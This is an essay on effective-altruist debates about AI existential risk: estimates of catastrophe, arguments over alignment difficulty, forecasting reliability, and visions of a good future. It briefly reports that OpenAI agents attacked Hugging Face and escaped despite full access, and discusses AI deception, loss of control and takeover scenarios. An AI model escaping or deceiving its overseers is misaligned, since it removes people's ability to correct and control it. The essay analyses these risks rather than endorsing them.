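In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2025), Thorstad questions the idea that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Economists have estimated that keeping up the historical growth in transistors per chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as running experiments or building chip factories, can also stall progress, however fast the other steps become. Huge increases in computing power have often led to only modest improvements in what computers can do.

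Tom Davidson of Forethought and Daniel Eth have examined whether diminishing returns are strong enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. If AI systems do the research, and software twice as good does it twice as fast, the answer depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total effort ever put into AI software doubles. If *r* is ½, doubling the quality takes four times the total effort, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Doublings get quicker if *r* is above 1; at 2, for example, each takes only about 1.4 times the total effort. Davidson and Eth think *r* could well be above 1, though the data are poor and a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow progress.

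So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and AI could be dangerous without one. Ord doubts that self-improving AI would set one off, but he still puts the risk at 10%.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous". He stood by that view in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), in which he declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate about AI risk. In a passage quoted in Alexander's reply, Pinker argues that worriers wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

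Pinker doesn't deny that some people are more intelligent than others. In remarks Hanania reprinted in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he compares general intelligence to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine will often have a better sound system too, but that doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a supervehicle.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He compares intelligence to size, which is also ambiguous, since one person can be taller and another fatter, but a cruise ship is still bigger than both. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also recalls that Pinker doubted in 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, that larger models would fix such failures,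 which they later did.

Alexander makes the stronger argument in this exchange. He doesn't need a theory of intelligence to expect a long trend to continue, and Pinker has a poor record of predicting where it would stop. But Alexander doesn't fully answer the point about experiments. A very intelligent AI might still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial, and delays like that are one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion.

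Pinker also says that stories such as the paperclip maximiser rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, and on assuming that an AI would pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad makes the more serious version of Pinker's objection, because he accepts that power is useful but questions how much of it an AI would want.

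In 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted Pinker's complaint that parts of the effective altruism community start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". That is a fair warning about long arguments, but Carlsmith shared the concern. His estimate was 5% because he thought several of his own assumptions might be false.

Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly AI companies would release products, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

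Pinker (2026) continued the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, citing Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. He also pointed out that 2027, the most likely year according to *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, was only about six weeks away. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 won't refute the scenario.

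### Is AI easy to control?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the most direct case for optimism about alignment in their 2023 essay "AI Is Easy to Control". They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, which they consider a tail risk that deserves some attention. They argue that parents and societies pass on values fairly well without seeing inside a child's head, and that AI developers have more control than parents do. Developers can read and change every number in a network, and can test it in as many artificial situations as they like. Training also adjusts the whole network, which should leave little room for secret plans that don't improve performance. And because human writing is full of moral judgements, Belrose and Pope expect a system to learn human values early, before it is clever enough to deceive anyone.

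Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied that this argument mainly applies to systems like today's language models. He expects the most dangerous systems to work more like human brains and to learn much more by trial and error. If he is right, a model's early exposure to human writing is less reassuring. Yudkowsky's complaint about unreadable networks applies here too, because a developer who can see and change every number in a network still needs a way to work out which ones to change.

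A company also might not make the effort to control a system, even if it can. OpenAI had complete access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they still escaped.

Pope helped make Turner more optimistic about alignment, but Turner still told Shapira that his P(doom) is 25%. So even a researcher who accepts much of the case for optimism can put the risk far above 1%.

### What superforecasters expect

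The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, explained their reasoning to one another and revised their answers over several months. The medians for AI were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
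| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The superforecasters thought extinction was about an eighth as likely as the experts did. Neither row includes futures in which people survive but lose control, so the experts' 3% differs from the 2026 summit's 25% partly because the questions were different.

One reason to expect a low figure for extinction is that killing everyone is hard. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied whether AI could do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They said the threat "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, goes further, telling Mounk that he ranks extinction by AI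 alongside aliens landing tomorrow and that the real existential risks are biological warfare and nuclear war. But one of the main worries about AI is that it could make biological warfare easier, so these risks may not be as separate as he suggests.

The institute later looked into why forecasters disagree so much. In 2023 it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discuss the question for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In practice the groups were nearly as far apart as before, although the ratio between their medians fell from 250 to about 167.

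The disagreement was more than a misunderstanding. The sceptics thought that dramatic changes usually take longer than people expect, and that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. The worried group gave more weight to the arguments about what a much more intelligent system would do. The groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, with a median of about 30% among the sceptics and about 40% in the worried group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, although an 80-year deadline made it look like a disagreement about whether a disaster would ever happen.

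This makes the forecasters' record on the speed of AI progress important. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July.

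After a miss like that, people who think the risk is low because AGI is far away should probably raise their estimates, but those who think alignment is easy or extinction is hard to bring about have less reason to. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their level of worry about the long term. The results therefore weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI, but they don't show that people who worry more are better forecasters.

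### Is a made-up number better than none?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. They first made the case in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reposted it in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They say that putting a number on vague intuitions makes them look like the product of a validated method when no such method exists, though they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead.

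They consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has happened. People have tried to learn from animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in estimating whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory describes how AI and society will develop.

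That leaves personal judgement, which deserves some weight if the forecaster has a good record. But a record on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. A common scoring rule penalises forecasters by the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance, someone who says 1% scores on average only 0.00008 points worse than someone who correctly says 0.1%. Saying 50% when the truth is 60% adds 0.01 points to the average penalty, over a hundred times as much. A superforecaster could therefore earn an excellent record while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare disaster. This weakens the case for the superforecasters' 0.38% at least as much as the case for the worriers' 25%.

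Michael Vermeer of RAND calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, the Los Angeles Times reports. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares AI researchers trading percentages to a late-night dorm conversation. It adds that most of them know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect the catastrophe to come. That is a good reason to consult biologists, but RAND's researchers did study pathogens and still couldn't rule out extinction.

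Effective altruists usually reply that governments have to make decisions whether or not anyone has a validated model. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and that a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the programme is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

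which is true if *p* is above 0.1%. A government that accepts the other figures and rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as though *p* is below 0.1%. Refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the judgement, and makes it harder for anyone to check.

This reply is right that doing nothing is also a bet. But the government's decision implies only a limit on *p*, and only if the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, an assumption as hard to justify as *p* itself. The calculation also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download, it owes those companies a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. This is a stronger argument against burdensome restrictions than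 against research or monitoring, for which a rough sense that the risk isn't negligible may be enough.

Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, improved forecasting by making people define an outcome, set a deadline and wait. That method is little use for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also gets AI forecasters to predict smaller AI disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check those forecasts, and the results may help them judge larger risks. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

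More fundamentally, Harford worries that even an accurate number might not help. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but neglected to ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government can't learn from "10%" whether to worry about runaway agents, engineered viruses or a coup. He suspects that exchanging P(doom) estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI. Sometimes it surely is, but Carlsmith's estimate is an exception, since most of it explains what would have to go wrong.

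### What 241 language models answered

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. He asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered and averaged the answers.

| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
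|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models, November 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, and they almost never gave deliberate misuse. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but no higher. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

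Kauk concludes that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written. If they were independent measurements, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys and estimates by people such as Ord, and their developers trained them further to give acceptable answers. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk notes that more may have relied on them without mentioning it. Citing the models' 10% in support of the human estimates would therefore count many of the same opinions twice. The narrow range could also mislead people who ask a chatbot about the risk, because it suggests a consensus that human experts don't have.

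More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. The higher estimates might reflect information about the models' own abilities that weaker models lack, or more training on the writing of people who worry about AI. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data, and whether they follow the models' measured capabilities.

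## What good future do effective altruists hope advanced AI will bring?

A P(doom) estimate covers only the worst outcomes, so two people who both say 10% can disagree completely about the other 90%. Several leading effective altruists hope that, if humanity avoids catastrophe, AI will help people cure diseases, live much longer and become far richer, and that humans or their successors might eventually settle other star systems. Most of these writers think such a future is possible but don't predict it. The most optimistic is Toby Ord, who in 2020 gave about even odds that humanity would eventually achieve something close to the best future open to it. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future after that to be less than a tenth as good as it could be.

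### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse, describes the most near-term and concrete of these hopes. They think AI that can replace human researchers could greatly extend healthy life and give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy". They also hope for tools that make governments more competent and help people cooperate.

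MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in a decade, provided companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, overall research effort should start to grow enormously. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require a 1,000-fold increase in research effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Even on their conservative projection, AI's research capability would grow ten-billion-fold in the ten years after it matched humans.

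Abundance also needs factories, so they consider what would happen if robots could do most physical work. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. It can work about five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. If electricity and upkeep cost $25,000, it pays for itself in less than six months, and its owner can spend the proceeds on more robots. Energy wouldn't run out soon either. Humans produce about 0.01% as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, and could have 100 times as much by capturing what falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts.

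Today's general-purpose robots are not nearly this good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person. They also expect AI to speed up drug development less than it speeds up mathematics or computer science, because clinical trials take time. So longer healthy lives, which most people would probably want first from this future, may be among the slower parts to arrive.

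The speed of AI-driven progress could itself spoil this good future. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes what would have happened if the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

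MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a good future depends on more than alignment, contrary to a common view. Even with aligned AI, a small group might seize power, someone might invent terrible new weapons, or countries might race to grab resources in space. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems, but people will need to make decisions about others before it exists.

### Digital people and distant stars

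In 2021 Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He thought AI might automate scientific research, which could lead to "digital people", computer simulations of minds detailed enough to be conscious and deserve rights. Digital people wouldn't have to age or fall ill. They could make copies of themselves and live anywhere computers can run, so they could settle other star systems far more easily than we could.

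But they could also make a bad society permanent. Dictators normally lose power when they die or rebels overthrow them. Karnofsky pointed out that whoever controlled a virtual world might program it to reverse any change they disliked, including their own loss of power.

Ord takes a similarly long view in *The Precipice*. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. The galaxy has over 100 billion stars, and Ord notes that travellers who could cross six light years at a time could reach almost all of them by settling one star after another. He also thinks life could be far better than it is now, and treats people's best moments as a hint of how much better.

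He doesn't describe an ideal society, though. He wants humanity to make itself safe from existential catastrophe first, then take as long as it needs over a "Long Reflection" about what sort of future would be best. Besides extinction and the collapse of civilisation, he worries that people might choose a bad future without noticing, for example by permanently overlooking some serious injustice or replacing themselves with machines that can't feel anything.

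Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was mostly about what could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he supposes that everything goes right, and asks what people would do all day. Machines would do every job better, but he thinks unemployment would be only part of the problem, because much of what people do outside work also has a practical purpose. A pill might keep them as healthy as exercise does, and a robot might bring up their children better than they could. People could then lose the sense that anything depends on them.

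Bostrom is still fairly hopeful. He thinks lives in such a world could contain great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also find purpose in games, traditions and promises to one another.

### Which of this do they expect?

Several of these writers give probabilities, but for quite different things.

| Writer | What the probability covers | Figure |
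|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to its best possible future | About 1 in 2 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that can automate scientific research, or something with a similar effect, arrives | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 |
| Bostrom, 2024 | None: he assumes success and asks what would follow | None |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | A century of technological progress within a decade, beginning soon after AI matches humans | More likely than not |
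| MacAskill, 2025 | Humanity survives this century | Above 80% |

Only Ord's figure is a forecast of a flourishing future. Karnofsky's dates are for a technology that he thought could lead to either utopia or dystopia. He later gave humanity roughly even odds of things going well even if it stays reckless, but that outcome could fall far short of the best possible future.

Ord's figure also shows how much he expects to depend on this century. His one-in-six estimate of total existential risk gives humanity a five-in-six chance of getting through the next hundred years. If it also has an even chance of eventually fulfilling its potential, then its chance of doing so after getting through is

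0.50 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. He explained that he was optimistic about a civilisation that had learned to manage such risks. MacAskill is much less optimistic about what comes afterwards.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, an August 2025 essay series, MacAskill separates two ways of improving the long-run future. "Surviving" means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "flourishing" is how good the future is if humanity avoids them. He values a catastrophe at about 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the future's expected value if humanity survives.

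| Case | Chance of survival | Share of achievable value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| Much better future | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |
| Best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

MacAskill starts from round numbers that he calls "close to my views". He thinks the chance of survival is above 80% and the share of value is below 10%. The 30% is only illustrative. With an 80% chance of survival and a 10% share of value, removing every risk to survival adds 0.02. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If he assumes a 95% chance of survival and a 5% share of value, the ratio is 361.

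The ratio depends on both estimates. On this arithmetic, more is at stake in flourishing whenever the chance of survival is higher than the expected share of value. With the summit leaders' median estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe and MacAskill's 10% share, the ratio is still 27. But if humanity had only about a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then with the same 10% share, guaranteeing survival would add 0.095 and perfecting the future only 0.045, so survival would matter about twice as much.

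MacAskill thinks the simple calculation may overstate the value of survival. A world that would have destroyed itself without a last-minute rescue is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If rescued worlds achieve only 5% of what is possible, guaranteeing survival adds 0.01 instead of 0.02.

This conflicts with Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Maxipok is a good guide if nearly all futures without a catastrophe are about equally good, but if some are ten times better than others, it doesn't account for most of the value at stake.

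The calculation doesn't show that a donor should stop working on survival, because it compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. If a programme raised the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, it would add 0.001 to the future's expected value. Work on flourishing would match that by raising the share of value from 10% to 10.125%, but no one knows how to measure such a small change or reliably bring it about. MacAskill thinks flourishing gets less attention than survival, partly because almost everybody already has selfish reasons to avoid disaster. But he thinks the strongest argument against his view is uncertainty about how much progress people can make, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance.

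### Why a near-best future might be hard to reach

MacAskill's 10% is compatible with a wonderful future, though it seems gloomy. He describes a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything we now want. He thinks the step from today's world to that utopia could be tiny compared with the step from there to the best futures we could achieve. One of the essayists, apparently Moorhouse, acknowledges in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that expressing futures as fractions of the best one can make them sound barren. He says it would be a mistake to think of them that way, since our own world with all its pain removed might score only a tiny fraction.

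The fractions can be so small partly because possible futures differ so much in size. MacAskill and Moorhouse say solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as the huge expansion they imagine on Earth. If doubling the number of equally happy people makes a future twice as good, a perfect society that never leaves Earth might achieve less than a billionth of what is possible.

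MacAskill and Moorhouse call a near-best future "eutopia". Their essay "No Easy Eutopia" argues that a civilisation could do most things right and still lose most of the future's potential value through a single mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or filling the galaxy with the wrong kind of life. Past societies made moral mistakes on this scale, such as slavery, and many respectable people saw nothing wrong with them.

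A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose the value of the future depends on five things, and a civilisation does 60% as well as possible on each. If these multiply, it achieves

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8% of the best future. If the five things simply add up, it achieves 60%.

Multiplying makes sense when a single flaw can remove all the value. If a civilisation consists entirely of machines that feel nothing, for example, its excellent laws may do no good. But Soares's complaint about multiplying middling numbers applies here too, because many good things keep their value when something else is missing. A just society with mediocre art is still mostly good. The 10% therefore depends heavily on how many of the possible flaws would remove all the value, as a lack of feelings might, and how many would remove only a little, as mediocre art does.

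### Could people find their way there anyway?

Even if few possible futures are very good, people are more likely to reach one if they try to. Future people may be much wiser than we are and have superintelligent advisers, and they may correct mistakes that we can't see. A reader commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* finds it quite plausible that people disagree about what is best only because our species hasn't thought things through. But the reader adds that whoever controls the first superintelligence could prefer a world in which they can bully everyone.

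MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right values and act on them. They take more seriously the idea that people could reach a good future by keeping their different values and bargaining with each other. Suppose some people want only a long, comfortable life on Earth, while others want to fill distant galaxies with happy beings. Each group can have almost everything it wants, because the first has no use for the galaxies and the second needs very little of Earth.

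This seems to be the best reason to think MacAskill's 10% is too low. People have rarely agreed about morality, but even those with very different beliefs trade all the time. Bargaining only works for those with something to offer, though, so it does little for animals or for digital minds without legal rights. It can fail completely if one group has taken power. It also allows extortion, since someone could threaten to create terrible suffering unless others meet their demands.

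MacAskill's fractions are also meaningful only if very different futures can be measured on one scale. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about people who already exist will care little if galaxies stay empty, and may count the common-sense utopia as close to perfect. A religious person may think the best future depends on whether people worship God, and extra energy doesn't help people do that.

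MacAskill replies that people can share his concern without believing in objective moral facts. They can read "the best future" as the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. This answers the charge that he assumes moral realism, but it doesn't produce a shared scale. Two people could reflect carefully and still want different things, in which case they would mean different things by "10%".

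He also says that people now have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one would be a great mistake. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He suggests that in a viatopia existential risk would be very low, people with many moral outlooks would thrive, and society would make major decisions thoughtfully while keeping its options open. Viatopia is much less prescriptive than a traditional utopia, and resembles the conditions for Ord's Long Reflection. It still isn't neutral, because someone who is certain they know the one right way to live has little reason to want options kept open.

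MacAskill's view also shows how misleading a P(doom) can be. If humanity became permanently stuck in a future only 10% as good as the best one, that would arguably be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone alive was healthy and happy. So someone with his views could truthfully report a very high chance of existential catastrophe and still expect a future far better than the present.

### When a bigger future is a worse one

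Some effective altruists worry more about how much suffering a large future could contain. They call the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering an "s-risk". Brian Tomasik, one of the first to write about it at length, thinks that settling space is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann describes the main ways suffering on this scale could happen. Future people might cause it as a by-product of getting something they want, inflict it deliberately out of malice or to carry out a threat, or spread wild animal suffering to other planets.

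Factory farming shows how suffering can be a by-product. Growing wealth and better technology gave people cheap meat, and the animals suffer although hardly anyone wants them to. Digital minds could suffer in a similar way if they do useful work and have no rights. Someone could copy a suffering mind millions of times for very little money.

MacAskill argued for cautious optimism in *What We Owe the Future*. He expects the very best futures to be more likely than the very worst, because people often create good things because they are good but rarely create bad things because they are bad. This argument is reasonable for deliberate cruelty, but less reassuring about suffering that people cause through indifference, which is how factory farming came about.

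How much this worry changes the value of survival depends partly on how a person weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 95% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 5% chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −1. The expected value given survival is

0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.045.

Someone who gives suffering three times as much weight would value the second future at −3, and get

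0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.055.

The two people agree about what is likely to happen, but the first should want to raise humanity's chance of survival, while the second might think that raising it would make the future worse on average. The numbers are only illustrative. Even a small chance of a terrible future can matter a great deal to someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness.

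People who focus on suffering don't generally conclude that anyone should try to end humanity. Baumann and others argue for working with people who have different values and concentrating on preventing the worst outcomes, such as cruel dictators, conflicts between powerful AI systems and the mistreatment of digital minds. MacAskill says his series isn't opposed to this work, and that reducing s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much they think can be done. His list of promising work on flourishing includes preventing concentrations of human power and deciding what rights digital beings should have, which would also help prevent some of the futures Baumann fears.

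## Does reducing the risk serve the good future or delay it?

For longtermists, reducing the risk from AI is mainly a way of reaching the good future, and waiting a few decades for safer AI would lose very little compared with missing that future. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the same wait is a serious loss, because many of them will die before any cures arrive. Nick Bostrom has written the best-known argument for each position, one in 2003 and one in 2026. The theory supports effective altruists who say they manage the risk in order to secure a good outcome, but how much delay it allows depends on whether they mean a good outcome for people alive today or for future generations as well.

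### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, opens with an apparent argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. On either estimate, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

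But extinction would lose all of these lives, while a delay loses only those that would have fitted into the extra time. Suppose civilisation could last *T* years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of *d* years then costs *d*/*T* of the total value, and cutting the risk of extinction by *p* gains *p* of it. The cut is worth the delay as long as

*d* < *p* × *T*.

If the future would last one billion years, humanity should be willing to wait up to ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed.

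Longtermist writing often pairs fear of doom with hope for a magnificent future because the bigger the possible future, the worse it would be to lose it, and the less a delay matters by comparison. The part of Bostrom's article about safety also seems to have had more influence than the part about speed. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism now typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

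The result depends much less on the size of the numbers than on the moral assumptions. Even if humanity lasts only a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10,000 years. But the argument requires that extra happy lives add value and that they count for about as much in the distant future as they do now. Bostrom thinks the argument still works with some discounting of the future, but a steady 1% a year is too much. At that rate the whole future is worth only about 100 times as much as the present year, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year.

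### Waiting is dangerous too

The ten-million-year figure also depends on nothing else destroying humanity in the meantime. Ord's estimates put the risk from everything other than AI at roughly 7% over the next century, or 0.07% a year. If a well-aligned superintelligence would end those other dangers, each year spent waiting for it must reduce the AI risk by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a tiny reduction, but it is about 700,000 times what Bostrom's formula requires to justify a year's delay.

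Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these two dangers. In his model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would raise its chance of surviving the launch by more than the risk of waiting that year. Suppose an AI launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If waiting carries a background risk of 0.07% a year, it is best to launch after about 32 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 0.7%. If the background risk is 0.3% a year, it is best to launch after about 19 years, at an AI risk of 2.8%.

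These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows whether safety research could keep up that pace for decades. But Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So even someone who gives full weight to future generations has a reason to build superintelligence eventually, if it would protect those generations from other dangers. He adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles, so spreading safety techniques wouldn't always reduce the total risk, since it might lead some of them to launch sooner.

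### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, applies the 2003 argument to practical decisions. People who follow it ignore small differences in timing and consider only whether an action makes catastrophe less likely. The rule is convenient because nobody can calculate the value of the whole future before deciding what to fund.

MacAskill's objection is that some futures without a catastrophe are far better than others, and an example with invented numbers shows how this could matter in practice. Suppose governments could make AI safer by giving a single world authority the power to inspect and shut down any computing centre. This would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 90%. But the authority would also be hard to remove and intolerant of dissent, so humanity, if it survived, could expect to achieve only 20% of the value possible instead of 30%.

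| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Share of achievable value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the authority | 80% | 30% | 0.24 |
| With the authority | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |

Maxipok favours the authority, although it makes the future worse on average.

A defender could reply that a permanent and oppressive world government would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the 90% should be lower. That is right by the usual definition. But if every future that falls well short of the best counts as a catastrophe, maxipok amounts to making the future as good as possible, which adds no guidance. The rule is most useful for choices that mainly affect whether humans survive and stay in control, and is a poor guide to choices about who holds power afterwards. AI policy involves many choices of both kinds.

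Effective altruists who focus on preventing suffering have another reason to reject maxipok, because they care about which kind of survival a policy makes more likely.

### If only people alive today count

Many people don't believe there is a moral reason to create additional happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist, and leaving galaxies empty harms no one. Bostrom also discussed this view in the 2003 article. Extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each person alive, which he thought would put it in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease.

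He also argued that if new technology might let people already alive live for an extremely long time, they would have far more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age shortly before the technology arrived. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of such a breakthrough within their lifetimes below 1%. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, while someone who counted all future people should always choose safety.

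A rough calculation shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to benefit people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence would end ageing and a failed one would kill everybody, a person benefits only if she is still alive at the launch and the launch goes well. A year's delay lowers the average person's chance of being alive by about 0.75%, so to break even it must raise the chance of success by the same proportion. This requires cutting the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, or less if the risk is already high.

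One percentage point therefore buys a delay of about 16 months, instead of ten million years.

This break-even point depends on how many years of life AI would add. If success gave everyone centuries, someone who died while waiting would lose about as much as someone killed by AI. But if it added only 20 years to an average of 40 remaining, someone who died this year would lose about 20 years by missing it, while the average person would lose 60 in an extinction. A year's delay would then need to cut the risk by only about 0.25 points. If AI also made life better, a delay would need to cut the risk by more, because everyone waiting, including those who survive, would go another year without the improvement.

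### Bostrom's 2026 model

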